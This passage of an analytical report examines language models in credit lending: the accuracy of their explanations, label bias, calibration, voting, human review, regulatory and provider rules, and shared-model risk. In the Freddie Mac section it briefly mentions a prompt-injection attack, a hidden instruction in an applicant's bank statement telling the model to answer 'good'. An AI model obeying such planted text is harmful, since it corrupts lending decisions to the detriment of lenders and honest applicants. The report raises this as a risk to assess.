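| Length of loan | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Interest rate | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Share of available credit in use | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Grade | 1.3 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Grade is Lending Club's own risk rating, from A to G, and sub-grade divides each grade into five. Of the ten features, grade mattered most to all three language models and least to LightGBM. These rankings overstate the difference, because sub-grade already contains the grade and LightGBM gains little from using both. The difference is clearer for loan length, which was LightGBM's third most important feature and had almost no effect on Gemma or Qwen.

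A lender could not safely copy the top of this table into an adverse action notice. "Your grade was too low" refers to an internal rating, much like the references to internal standards that are insufficient under Regulation B. The lender would have to find out which facts produced the grade.

A higher interest rate lowered the language models' estimates of repayment but raised LightGBM's. LightGBM's pattern seems backwards, but it may correct for the effect the sub-grade has already had on the estimate. A US lender would have to disclose such a factor if it were a principal reason for a refusal, however odd it seemed.

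AlMarri et al. checked the language models' own explanations by asking each model whether a feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. They describe the results for two features, sub-grade and debt-to-income ratio. Five of the six answers matched the direction of the model's SHAP values. The exception was Gemma's answer that a higher debt-to-income ratio counts against an applicant, although high ratios raised the model's estimates of repayment. A notice based on that answer could list debts as a reason for refusal when they had in fact helped the applicant.

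This is weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests with its claim that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP. It is one mismatch in six, in a model from 2024. The SHAP values were based on only four sampled orders per loan, and probably few of the 250 loans had very high ratios. The question was also general and did not mention any applicant. The models wrote an explanation for each loan, but AlMarri et al. give no figure for how often those explanations agreed with SHAP.

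### Copying a list of reasons and guessing one

A lender could instead let a fitted classifier make the decision and use a language model only to explain it. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this idea with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. They fitted a logistic regression and XGBoost to Lending Club loans with 24 features, then ranked the features by their contribution to each prediction. They used SHAP to calculate the contributions for XGBoost. For the logistic regression, they multiplied each feature's weight by its value, which divides the prediction exactly among the features.

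In the first version, the language model acted as a translator. It received the finished ranking in the prompt and had to return it in the same order. Across 3,000 replies covering 500 loans, the only mistake was that Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". This shows that the models can copy a list reliably, but the prompt forbade any prose, so the test did not cover whether they can turn a list into accurate sentences.

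In the second version, the language model had to work out the reasons itself. Its prompt included the borrower's details and the predicted risk, but not the ranking, and some prompts also included two solved examples. The model picked four features as the largest contributors. The table shows the average share of the classifier's top four features that the language model found. The last row is a calculated baseline.

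| Method | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |
| Four features at random | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Without examples, the best results were only slightly above chance, and Claude and Gemini did worse than chance on the logistic regression. For 381 of the 500 loans, Claude named none of that classifier's top four features, probably because it chose features that usually matter in lending, while this classifier relied on others.

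Two examples helped considerably, especially with the logistic regression, whose weights are the same for every borrower. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo found all four features for only 13 of 500 loans.

The low scores somewhat overstate the disagreement. The 24 features include near-duplicates, such as grade and sub-grade, or the top and bottom of a credit score range only four points wide, and naming the wrong one of a pair counts as a miss. The solved examples were also extreme cases, the riskiest and safest loans in the training data. For the logistic regression, the safe example was a borrower with a recorded income of $6 million, so it is a poor guide to ordinary applicants.

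The reasons also depended on how many the researchers asked for, whereas a record of the classifier's reasons would not change with the length of the list. When GPT-4 Turbo had to rank all 24 features for the logistic regression without examples, its first five included 39% of the true top five, compared with 21% by chance. When it had to name only four, it did barely better than chance.

These results show that a lender who asks a model for reasons without giving it the classifier's calculations gets a plausible guess. They do not directly measure how well the models explain their own labels, because the models were explaining another system's predictions.

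### A fluent explanation with the directions reversed

Giving a language model the right factors does not guarantee a correct explanation. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model that combined five classifiers and calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. They then gave the four largest contributions, with their directions, to phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and had it write a short explanation.

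In one case examined closely, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model predicted a 94% risk of default.

| Feature | Measured effect on risk | What phi-2 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | raised it, by far the most | nothing |
| Renting a home | raised it | raised it |
| Venture purpose | lowered it | raised it |
| Income | lowered it | raised it |
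| Age | lowered it slightly | raised it |

The explanation was fluent and gave the right risk level, but it left out the main reason and reversed three of the four factors it named. US lenders don't have to state a factor's direction, but a notice based on this text would still be wrong, because it would list income and venture purpose as reasons for refusal when both had counted in the applicant's favour. An applicant who believed the explanation might try to increase their income, when asking for a smaller loan would have helped far more.

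Pratama and Tseng suggest that what phi-2 had learned about lending in general overrode the evidence in the prompt. This fits its claims about age and venture purpose, since people often regard young borrowers and new businesses as risky, but not its claim about income, because a high income normally counts as a good sign. Phi-2 may instead have taken the high risk from the prompt and presented whatever it mentioned as a cause. Age was not among the four factors in the prompt, so phi-2 invented that claim rather than contradicting a stated direction of effect.

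The researchers acknowledge that one case cannot show how often this happens. Phi-2 also dates from 2023 and is very small by current standards. A leading 2026 model would probably follow the supplied directions much more reliably, but nobody appears to have measured this for credit explanations.

Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks on each explanation before anyone sends it:

- It names only factors that were in the prompt.
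- It gives each factor the right direction.
- It mentions the largest factor.

If a check fails, the software uses a fixed template. This explanation would have failed all three checks. The researchers did not test the checks on a larger sample. To run them, the software would first have to recognise which feature a phrase such as "home ownership status" refers to.

### Letting a fitted classifier supply the reasons

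Defenders of language models in lending can argue that these failures are avoidable if the fitted classifier makes the decision and supplies the reasons, the language model only puts them into words, and software checks the result. The evidence partly supports this arrangement. Language models copy a supplied list almost perfectly, and errors in the wording are easier to detect when the correct factors are on file.

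A fitted classifier can supply true reasons for a refusal only if it also makes the decision. If the language model decides instead, the refusal notice describes a different system from the one that refused the applicant. This could be misleading, because the SHAP values of AlMarri et al. show that the length of the loan affected LightGBM's predictions but hardly affected Gemma's or Qwen's. This supports using a fitted classifier to make the decision, but it does not provide reasons for a language model's one-word answer.

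The classifier's reasons are not always certain either. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of an application and fits a simple model to the predictions for them. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three, and the feature ranked first by LIME was eleventh under SHAP. The choice of method could therefore change which "principal reasons" an applicant receives. On average, the four largest factors made up 72% of the total size of all factors' contributions to an applicant's prediction, so a notice with four reasons would leave out more than a quarter of that total.

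Logistic regression mostly avoids this problem because its weights divide each prediction exactly among the inputs, but its predictions may be less accurate. In the same study, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.87, a random forest 0.94 and the combined model 0.95, so most of the gain did not require the most complicated system.

It is also unclear how much a language model adds to a US refusal notice. A lender can meet the requirement with a short list of reasons, such as "loan amount" and "length of residence". Ordinary software can print this list from the classifier's results without any risk of misstating whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant. A language model could be more useful in the European Union, where the explanation must enable the applicant to understand the procedure.

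A lender that lets the language model decide can still measure the model's reasons by applying SHAP to it. AlMarri et al. needed about 440 calls per loan, or roughly 110,000 per model for the 250 loans they examined. This may be affordable with a small model if the lender owes reasons only to refused applicants. The results would hold only for the prompt and model version used, so the lender would have to make the calls before the provider changed the model.

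## Tested ways to make the answer more dependable

Researchers have tried to remove label bias, make a model's answers more consistent and improve its probabilities. Most of their methods adjust scores the model has already produced, so they can't add information about who will repay. New information has to come from another source, such as records of past loans, a person's judgement or text that the application form leaves out. The main experiments on label bias and voting did not use loan data, so a lender would have to repeat them on its own applications.

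### Dividing out a bias towards one label

Contextual calibration is the correction that Zhao and colleagues built on their "N/A" test. For a credit prompt, the steps would be:

1. Keep the instruction and worked examples, but replace every fact about the applicant with "N/A".
2. Record the model's probabilities for "good" and "bad", scaled to add up to 1.
3. Repeat with other empty inputs, such as a blank, and average the results.
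4. Divide each real applicant's probabilities by these averages and choose the label with the higher result.

In this invented example, the correction changes the label from "good" to "bad".

| | "Good" | "Bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty application | 60% | 40% |
| Real applicant | 55% | 45% |
| Real divided by empty | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| Scaled to add up to 100% | 45% | 55% |

Every applicant whose original probability for "good" is below 60% now gets "bad". *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that with two labels, corrections of this kind only change the cut-off. Contextual calibration uses one cut-off for everyone, so the ranking of applicants and the AUC stay the same, and the model gets no better at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

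With no examples in the prompt, the method raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics from 43.9% to 73.9%. The gain was smaller where GPT-3 was already accurate. On film reviews with four examples, accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.3%. The gain also depended on the choice of empty input. In another test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man."

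Newer results are less encouraging. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tried contextual calibration with Qwen3-8B on five sets of reviews and social media posts. It lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and made the model slightly more likely to change its answer when the researchers reversed the numbering of the labels. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* found that the standard method almost completely fails on many sets of long labels. A version adjusted for length did much better on average, but it made Llama 3.1 8B worse on the two datasets with the fewest and simplest labels, and the labels "good" and "bad" are also few and simple.

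An empty loan application may not be neutral either. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem, in which the model tended to treat a question and answer as matching when both were "N/A". In lending, a missing income is a warning sign. If a model favours "bad" for an empty form because the facts are missing, dividing out that preference would make it too lenient towards people who filled in the form.

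Zhou and colleagues instead measured the bias on a batch of real inputs. They averaged each label's score over the batch and subtracted that average from the label's score for each input. This beat contextual calibration on average across 13 tasks with Google's PaLM 2. But the method treats any difference between the labels' average scores as bias. If 95% of applicants repay, a good model should score "good" higher on average, and removing that difference could label about half of all applicants "bad".

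### Averaging over label orders and wordings

A lender can cancel a bias towards the first or last option by asking the model twice, with "good" named first and then with "bad" named first, and averaging the two gaps between the labels' scores. If the gap in favour of "bad" is −0.1 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the average is 0.2, which gives "bad" a probability of 55%. Averaging removes a position effect that is equal and opposite in the two orders, but not a preference for the word "good" itself, which the model would have in either order.

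Asking twice doubles the computation. PriDe, a method from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), avoids most of the increase by measuring the effect of position in a small sample of cases. It then divides that effect out of the remaining answers, which need only one query each.

The numbering of labels and the placement of examples still affect leading models' answers. Wang and colleagues had ten such models sort film reviews into five grades at a temperature of 0. Reversing the numbering of the grades changed between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of a model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell 26 points when the worked examples came after the review instead of before it. Two labels are probably safer than five. When the number of grades was reduced to two, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that changed with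 reversed numbering fell by 17 points.

The remedies did little to improve accuracy. In the same study, averaging over label orders lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.1 points. PriDe raised it by 0.9 points but did not make the answers less sensitive to label order. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) reports accuracy gains of 0.40 to 1.05 points from showing a group of small models the options again in a random order. A lender that averages over both orders can guarantee that label order won't decide a case, but should not expect many more correct answers.

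The same approach works for the wording of the prompt. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) used eight versions of a prompt that differed in the role given to the model, the instruction and the required answer format. In robotics, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that averaging over more rewordings generally brought a model's confidence closer to its success rate.

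### Voting over repeated runs

Software can also send the same prompt many times and take the most common label. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of n runs is right (for odd n) is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The table applies the formula to two applicants.

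| Chance that one run is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 95% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 15% |

Voting nearly eliminates errors for the applicant whom the model usually labels correctly. For the other applicant, it makes a wrong label more likely and the results more consistent. Two single runs would disagree about that person 48% of the time, but two majority votes of 25 runs each would disagree only 26% of the time. A lender that checked only for consistency would see voting as an improvement for this applicant.

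When a model gives a one-word answer without reasoning first, a single run at a temperature of 0 gives almost the same result as a vote over many runs. Voting is more useful when the provider doesn't allow that setting, or when the model reasons before it answers and its reasoning varies between runs.

Across many applications, repeated runs also tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, estimates how many independent votes N runs are worth:

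effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the runs' errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight runs are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of runs is worth more than 3.3. Giving each run a different strategy did not solve the problem.

Polling different models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them gave the same wrong answer. A credit classifier has only two possible answers, "good" and "bad", so all the models that are wrong about an applicant give the same answer.

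### Recalibrating on past loans

A lender with past loans can correct the probabilities themselves. In Platt scaling, as *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies it, an analyst converts each raw probability p to log odds and fits two numbers, A and B, to recorded outcomes:

z = log(p / (1 − p))

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Az + B)))

Suppose the past loans give A = 0.4 and B = −0.8. An A below 1 makes extreme probabilities more moderate, and a negative B lowers the estimated risk overall.

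| Raw risk | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 3% | 10% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 52% |

In this example, the 16.7% cut-off from the five-to-one cost rule corresponds to a raw risk of about 12%. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) also describes isotonic regression, which replaces the smooth curve with steps that never go down. This method can fit more complicated errors.

Recalibration usually reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the gap between predictions and outcomes. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) used Platt scaling on a random forest's predictions of whether new employees at three firms would stay for 90 days. On data not used for the fitting, the average gap between predicted and actual rates fell from 8.4 to 5.4 percentage points at one firm, from 8.8 to 5.9 at another and from 6.3 to 3.8 at the third.

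Platt scaling doesn't improve the ranking of applicants, and using one correction for all applicants can leave calibration differences between groups. It also has to be refitted when the model or prompt changes. Platt scaling is a logistic regression with one feature, the language model's score. A lender with enough loans to fit it can often fit a logistic regression to the application's features, and should compare the two models.

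### Sending uncertain cases to a person

With corrected probabilities, a lender can let software decide the clear cases and have staff decide those near the cut-off. As a hypothetical example, staff could review everyone with a risk between 10% and 30%.

| Estimated risk | Applicants | Would default | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 620 | 31 | software approves |
| 10% to 16.7% | 130 | 17 | staff |
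| 16.7% to 30% | 110 | 26 | staff |
| Over 30% | 140 | 63 | software refuses |

Staff have 240 files to review. At 20 minutes each, this takes 80 hours, about half of one full-time job.

If the software decided these 240 cases with a cut-off of 16.7%, its errors would cost 169 units under the five-to-one rule, with 5 units for each of the 17 defaulters it approved and 1 for each of the 84 good customers it refused. If staff instead checked payslips and bank statements, approved 180 people of whom 18 defaulted, and refused 60 of whom 35 would have repaid, their errors would cost 125 units. The review is worth paying for only if the 80 hours of staff work cost less than the 44 units it saves.

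Staff review cannot fix the software's confident mistakes, because those cases never reach staff. The software's errors on the other 760 applicants cost 232 units, more than its errors on the middle group would have cost without review. A lender that used an instruction-tuned model's raw probabilities might also send very few cases to staff, because those probabilities tend to be close to 0% or 100%.

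If the provider hides the probabilities, a lender might run the model several times on each application and send staff the ones where the answers differ. But Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that agreement is a weak sign of correctness. GPT-4.1 answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times, with four options per question. At least 80% of its answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement questions from the same set. Weighting votes by the model's confidence doesn't solve this. Althoubi (2026) tested it in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* with 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none was significantly better than an unweighted vote.

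A lender can also ask the model for a grade instead of one of two labels. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) had models rate card transactions for fraud from 1 to 5. On one dataset, this raised the Matthews correlation from 0.37 to 0.80 for one model and from 0.18 to 0.32 for another, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.36 for a third. A lender could send the middle grades to staff, after checking on past loans that higher grades mean higher risk.

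### Fine-tuning on credit data

Fine-tuning gives the model information about past borrowers. It brought language models close to LightGBM's performance on Chilean loans, but CALM's training did not carry over to Lending Club. In the fraud study, fine-tuning three models on labelled transactions did not consistently work better than putting similar past cases in the prompt.

Some recent projects train models on financial records instead of using chat models. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes a model that the financial company Revolut trained on customers' event histories and then fine-tuned for several tasks. For credit scoring, its AUC was 1.6% higher than that of a model trained from scratch for the task. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on how well a model finds the rarer outcome, was 13.0% higher. These figures show the benefit of the earlier training, but they don't compare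 PRAGMA with a chat model or a simple classifier.

*LendNova* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on the raw text of credit bureau records, so that analysts don't have to turn the records into features by hand. The paper presents the system as a demonstration that this is feasible, not as a more accurate replacement for existing scores.

### Using a language model only to read text

A fitted classifier can also make the decision, using information that a language model supplies from text. In Datta and Prahallad's test, Claude's predictions did not improve the random forest because both had the same features. A borrower's description of the loan may contain information that such features lack.

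Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024), in *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, tested this on 119,101 Lending Club loans. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to estimate the risk of default from the borrower's description alone. They then gave BERT's score to XGBoost along with eight ordinary features, including income, debts and credit score.

| Input to XGBoost | AUC |
|---|---|
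| Length, tone and readability of the description | 0.531 |
| BERT score | 0.571 |
| Ordinary features | 0.658 |
| Ordinary features and BERT score | 0.664 |

The gain of 0.007 from adding the BERT score was statistically significant but small, and the test covered only approved loans.

The score also partly reflects how people write. Shorter descriptions tended to get higher risk scores, and the descriptions with the highest scores often contained spelling or grammatical errors. Of the highest-scoring loans that Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo list, only one defaulted. A lender that used such a score could penalise people writing in a second language, so it would need to test for this. Borrowers could also learn to write descriptions that get lower risk scores, since nobody verified the descriptions.

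Two other studies also report benefits from text. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2024) reports that adding written loan assessments to ordinary data improved predictions, particularly when ChatGPT wrote the assessments. In *Prompting is All You Need*, Wu, Dong and colleagues report better predictions from combining several kinds of text about consumer loans.

A lender could avoid some of the problems with a general text score by having the model extract specific facts instead. One borrower in the Lending Club data wrote that they were three months behind on another loan. Staff could check that fact, the classifier could give it a weight learned from past loans, and the lender could cite it in a refusal notice, none of which is possible with a score for the whole description.

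### An acceptance test

Before using any of these systems, a lender could test it on 2,000 recent loans from its own private records that no developer used to train, fit or recalibrate the system. The test should cover the complete system, including any voting or recalibration. The limits below are suggestions, and the lender should set its own before seeing any results.

| Check | What the lender does | What counts as failure |
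|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | Adds up the cost of the system's errors | Approving everyone or refusing everyone would cost no more |
| Logistic regression | Fits one to older loans and compares both on the test loans | The system's AUC or total cost is no better |
| Calibration | Compares predicted and actual default rates in ten groups of 200 | The Brier score is no better than a constant forecast's, or a group near the cut-off is off by more than 5 points |
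| Repeat runs | Sends every application twice | More than 1% of decisions change |
| Rewording | Changes the wording, layout and label order | Decisions change more than 1 point more often than in repeat runs |
| Matched pairs | Changes only race, sex, age, name or neighbourhood | The 95% interval for the approval gap extends beyond 1 point in either direction |
| Reasons | Changes the main stated reason in 200 refused applications and measures the effect on predicted risk | Any reason is missing from the file, or more than 5% have no effect or the opposite effect |

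A tie with logistic regression counts as failure because the regression is cheaper, gives the same answer every time and produces decisions that can be explained from the model itself. Both models should use the cut-off that would have cost the lender least on older loans. The calibration limit is 5 points because, if 15% of loans are bad, the rate in a group of 200 can easily be 5 points too high or too low by chance. The limit for repeat runs is strict but achievable. When Wang and colleagues repeated their film-review prompts at a temperature of 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed none of its 200 answers, while DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16%.

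The rule for matched pairs prevents a system from passing just because the test was small. Suppose the system refuses only the first version of the application in 30 of 2,000 pairs and only the second version in 26. The gap is 0.2 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.9, so the system passes. With 200 pairs and three such refusals on each side, the gap is zero, but the interval runs from about −2.4 to 2.4 points. That is too wide to pass, so the lender has to test more pairs. If the lender uses an anti-bias instruction, it should be in the prompt during this check, because such instructions have widened some gaps. The lender should also compare error rates between groups, which matched pairs cannot measure.

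With all 23 features of the credit card client data, Claude Sonnet 5 passes the first check. Under the five-to-one rule, its weighted error total is lower than the 1,558 from labelling every client a defaulter and the 2,210 from labelling none. It fails the second check because its AUC was below logistic regression's. A lender that already has a stronger classifier, such as a random forest, should compare Claude with that instead.

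## What is known of language models in actual lending, and who bears the errors

No published record shows a lender approving or refusing people based only on a language model's one-word answer. Lenders rarely disclose their prompts, so such a system could exist without outsiders knowing. Surveys and press reports mostly describe AI used for work done before the lending decision, and they often use "AI" to mean both language models and much older scoring software.

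### What lenders use the models for

A language model could do four jobs for a lender: read an applicant's documents, draft the credit memo (the written case that staff consider), score the applicant, or make the decision. Headline survey figures usually combine these jobs. In August 2025 the research firm Celent surveyed 106 US banks, credit unions and consumer finance companies. According to Zest AI, which sells lending software and published the results, 67% had carried out a generative AI strategy or would do so by 2026. Celent describes the same two-thirds as "in production or development", so the figure includes lenders still building their systems. McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* reports that most institutions were testing uses in credit and that 52% had made generative AI a priority.

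The most direct report of AI credit scoring covers business loans rather than consumer loans. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (October 2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. A language model probably drafts the memos, but the scores could come from a fitted classifier.

Fitted classifiers and other older methods probably account for much of what lenders call AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of firms used AI, but only 17% of the uses involved foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. In a 2026 letter, the Bank still listed credit risk assessment among the "edge cases" that AI was moving into.

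Representatives of financial institutions told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they were more cautious about using AI where reliability or explainability matters, according to Orrick's *GAO Report Reveals How Financial Institutions (And Their Regulators) Are Using AI* (2025). The GAO interviewed only four deposit-taking institutions and warns against generalising from its interviews.

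Applicants still face risks when a lender uses a language model only to read documents. Suppose a payslip shows $2,000 every two weeks, and the model records it as monthly pay. The applicant's annual income would be recorded as $24,000 instead of $52,000. If they pay $12,000 a year on debts, those payments would appear to take 50% of their income instead of 23%. A fitted classifier could then refuse them because of the income error, even if it made no mistakes in its own calculations.

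### Questions from supervisors and mortgage buyers

US bank supervisors have begun asking banks to map where they use AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 Reuters story in The Standard, attributes this to three unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, were making the requests in routine examinations.

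The supervisors asked about human oversight, "kill switches" for shutting a system down, and what data a system could reach or infer. They also asked about vendors and their subcontractors and, according to one of the story's sources, how a bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach. They were gathering information and had not restricted particular uses. The story lists credit underwriting among banks' uses of AI but gives no example of a language model deciding a loan.

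Mortgage lenders also answer to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many of their loans. Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announced AI requirements that took effect on March 3, 2026. It also lets lenders load Freddie Mac's rule book into generative AI tools, which could help staff check whether a loan qualifies for sale.

Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* reports that Freddie Mac requires lenders to assess their systems for specific kinds of attack, hold regular internal and external audits, monitor for bias and declining performance, and compensate Freddie Mac for losses caused by their use of AI. One possible attack on a language model is a hidden instruction in an applicant's bank statement to answer "good".

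Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) sets more general requirements. Since August 6, lenders have needed written policies, a named owner who reviews them at least yearly, and equally protective controls over vendors. The two-page letter sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a person to make the decision. A lender must tell Fannie Mae on request what kinds of AI it uses and how, so Fannie Mae could find out whether a lender relies on one-word answers, but the letter doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

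### The model providers' own rules

The companies that sell access to leading language models restrict the models' use in credit. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists approving, refusing and pricing loans as high-risk uses, and any creditworthiness assessment used for those decisions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) cover credit or finance in broader terms.

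| Provider | What the rule covers | Human involvement | Applicant told about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Credit decisions and assessments | Meaningful review by a qualified person who can change the result | Required |
| OpenAI | Automated high-stakes actions, including in credit | Human review | Not part of this rule |
| Google | Automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights, including in finance | Human supervision | Not part of this rule |

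A lender would break Anthropic's rule if it acted on Claude's "good" or "bad" without human review. Anthropic waives that review for some favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loan approvals.

The current policy also removes an exemption that a bank could have claimed for labels seen only by its staff. Under Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Usage policy update*, the high-risk requirements applied only to output shown to consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

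One remaining exemption covers cases where the model applies fixed rules without judging the individual. It would probably cover the three-rule debt test, even though a lightweight Google model gave wrong answers on that test under some wordings.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether lenders follow these rules. A provider sees the prompts, but not whether an employee read the file or just clicked "accept". Anthropic lists warnings, limits on use and loss of access as penalties, none of which compensates a refused borrower. The three companies' service rules also don't apply to a lender that runs another developer's downloadable model on its own computers, although that model's licence may impose conditions.

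### What each error costs the borrower

The five-to-one cost table for the German data includes only the lender's losses. A wrongful refusal costs the lender one unit of lost profit, but the applicant may lose a home purchase or a car needed for work, or turn to a more expensive lender. The applicant's losses don't appear in the lender's accounts, and because the loan was never made, there is no repayment record to show that the refusal was a mistake.

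A higher interest rate is harder to notice than a denial because the borrower still gets the loan and, without seeing other applicants' offers, has no reason to suspect a problem. On a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage at 6.5%, the 35 extra basis points that GPT-4 Turbo recommended for Black applicants would add about $70 a month, or about $25,000 over the term.

When the model wrongly answers "good", the lender and the borrower both lose. The borrower may face collection, a damaged credit record or the loss of their home. High interest and valuable collateral can offset the lender's losses but not the borrower's. If a lender earns 400 on a repaid loan and loses 600 on a default, for example, its approval threshold would be a 40% chance of default. It would profit on average from lending to people with a 35% chance of default. Better predictions would not protect those borrowers, because the lender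 would be approving them knowing the risk.

### One model at many lenders

A wrongful refusal does less harm if another lender approves the applicant. But when several lenders use the same model, they may all refuse the same person. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for this reliance on one shared system.

Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to five lenders, and every lender wrongly refuses 20% of them. For the table, also suppose that lenders sharing a model always give a person the same answer, while other lenders make their mistakes independently.

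| Lenders' systems | Refused by all five | Average wrongful refusals per person |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent systems | 3 | 1 |
| Three lenders share one model | 80 | 1 |
| All five share one model | 2,000 | 1 |

Each lender's accuracy is the same in every row, so no lender could detect the difference by testing its own system. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how concentrated errors are by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems erred independently. The ratio is 25 in the second row and 625 in the third. In the paper's experiments, which did not involve actual lenders, systems trained on the same data reliably concentrated their failures on the same people.

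In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall after adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each firm on its own than the method it replaces. Their model concerns hiring, where firms compete for the same candidates. Lending works differently, but there too a second opinion from the same source can't correct the first.

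Lenders already see many of the same credit records and scores, so fully independent decisions are an unrealistic baseline. But a shared score leaves lenders more room to differ than a shared label does. If two lenders both see a risk of 22%, one with a threshold of 16.7% refuses the applicant and one with a threshold of 25% approves. If both receive only the word "bad", the applicant loses the benefit of the second lender's greater tolerance for risk.

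Because wording can change a label, two lenders using the same model with different prompts might still disagree about a borderline applicant. That would give the applicant another chance, though for a reason unrelated to their finances. The applicant would lose that chance if both lenders bought the same finished product from one vendor. In the 2024 UK survey, a third of AI uses already came from third parties.

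Using different models may not make errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. With only two labels, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the important measure is how often they are wrong about the same applicant.

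Nobody appears to have published that figure for language models and loans. The closest evidence is that models from different developers are often biased in the same direction, as most were in each of the audits by Bowen and colleagues and by Chupilkin. These shared biases could hurt the same people at several lenders, but neither study followed an applicant from one lender to the next.

### How much a human reviewer can correct

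Human review is the main safeguard in the providers' rules, and in a PwC survey (2026), three out of four consumers wanted a person involved in loan approvals and closings. Whether review helps depends on how often reviewers overturn the model's mistakes. Suppose a model refuses 200 people, of whom 120 would have repaid, and staff follow its recommendation 90% of the time. Staff would then overturn 20 refusals, and even if all 20 of those applicants would have repaid, 100 other reliable borrowers would still be refused.

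Experiments give little reason to expect that people will always know when to rely on a risk score. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked people recruited online to make predictions about loans and about defendants awaiting trial with the help of a risk score. Participants were poor at judging the accuracy of the score and of their own predictions, and they relied on the score no more when it was right than when it was wrong.

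A score can also change how reviewers weigh risk. In a second experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 people simulate government decisions, including whether to grant loans. Seeing a risk score made participants more averse to risk, which reduced the amount of government aid by 8.3%. The participants were not loan officers, and they saw numerical scores instead of the word "bad". A one-word label gives a reviewer less information than a score because it doesn't distinguish a narrow refusal from a clear one.

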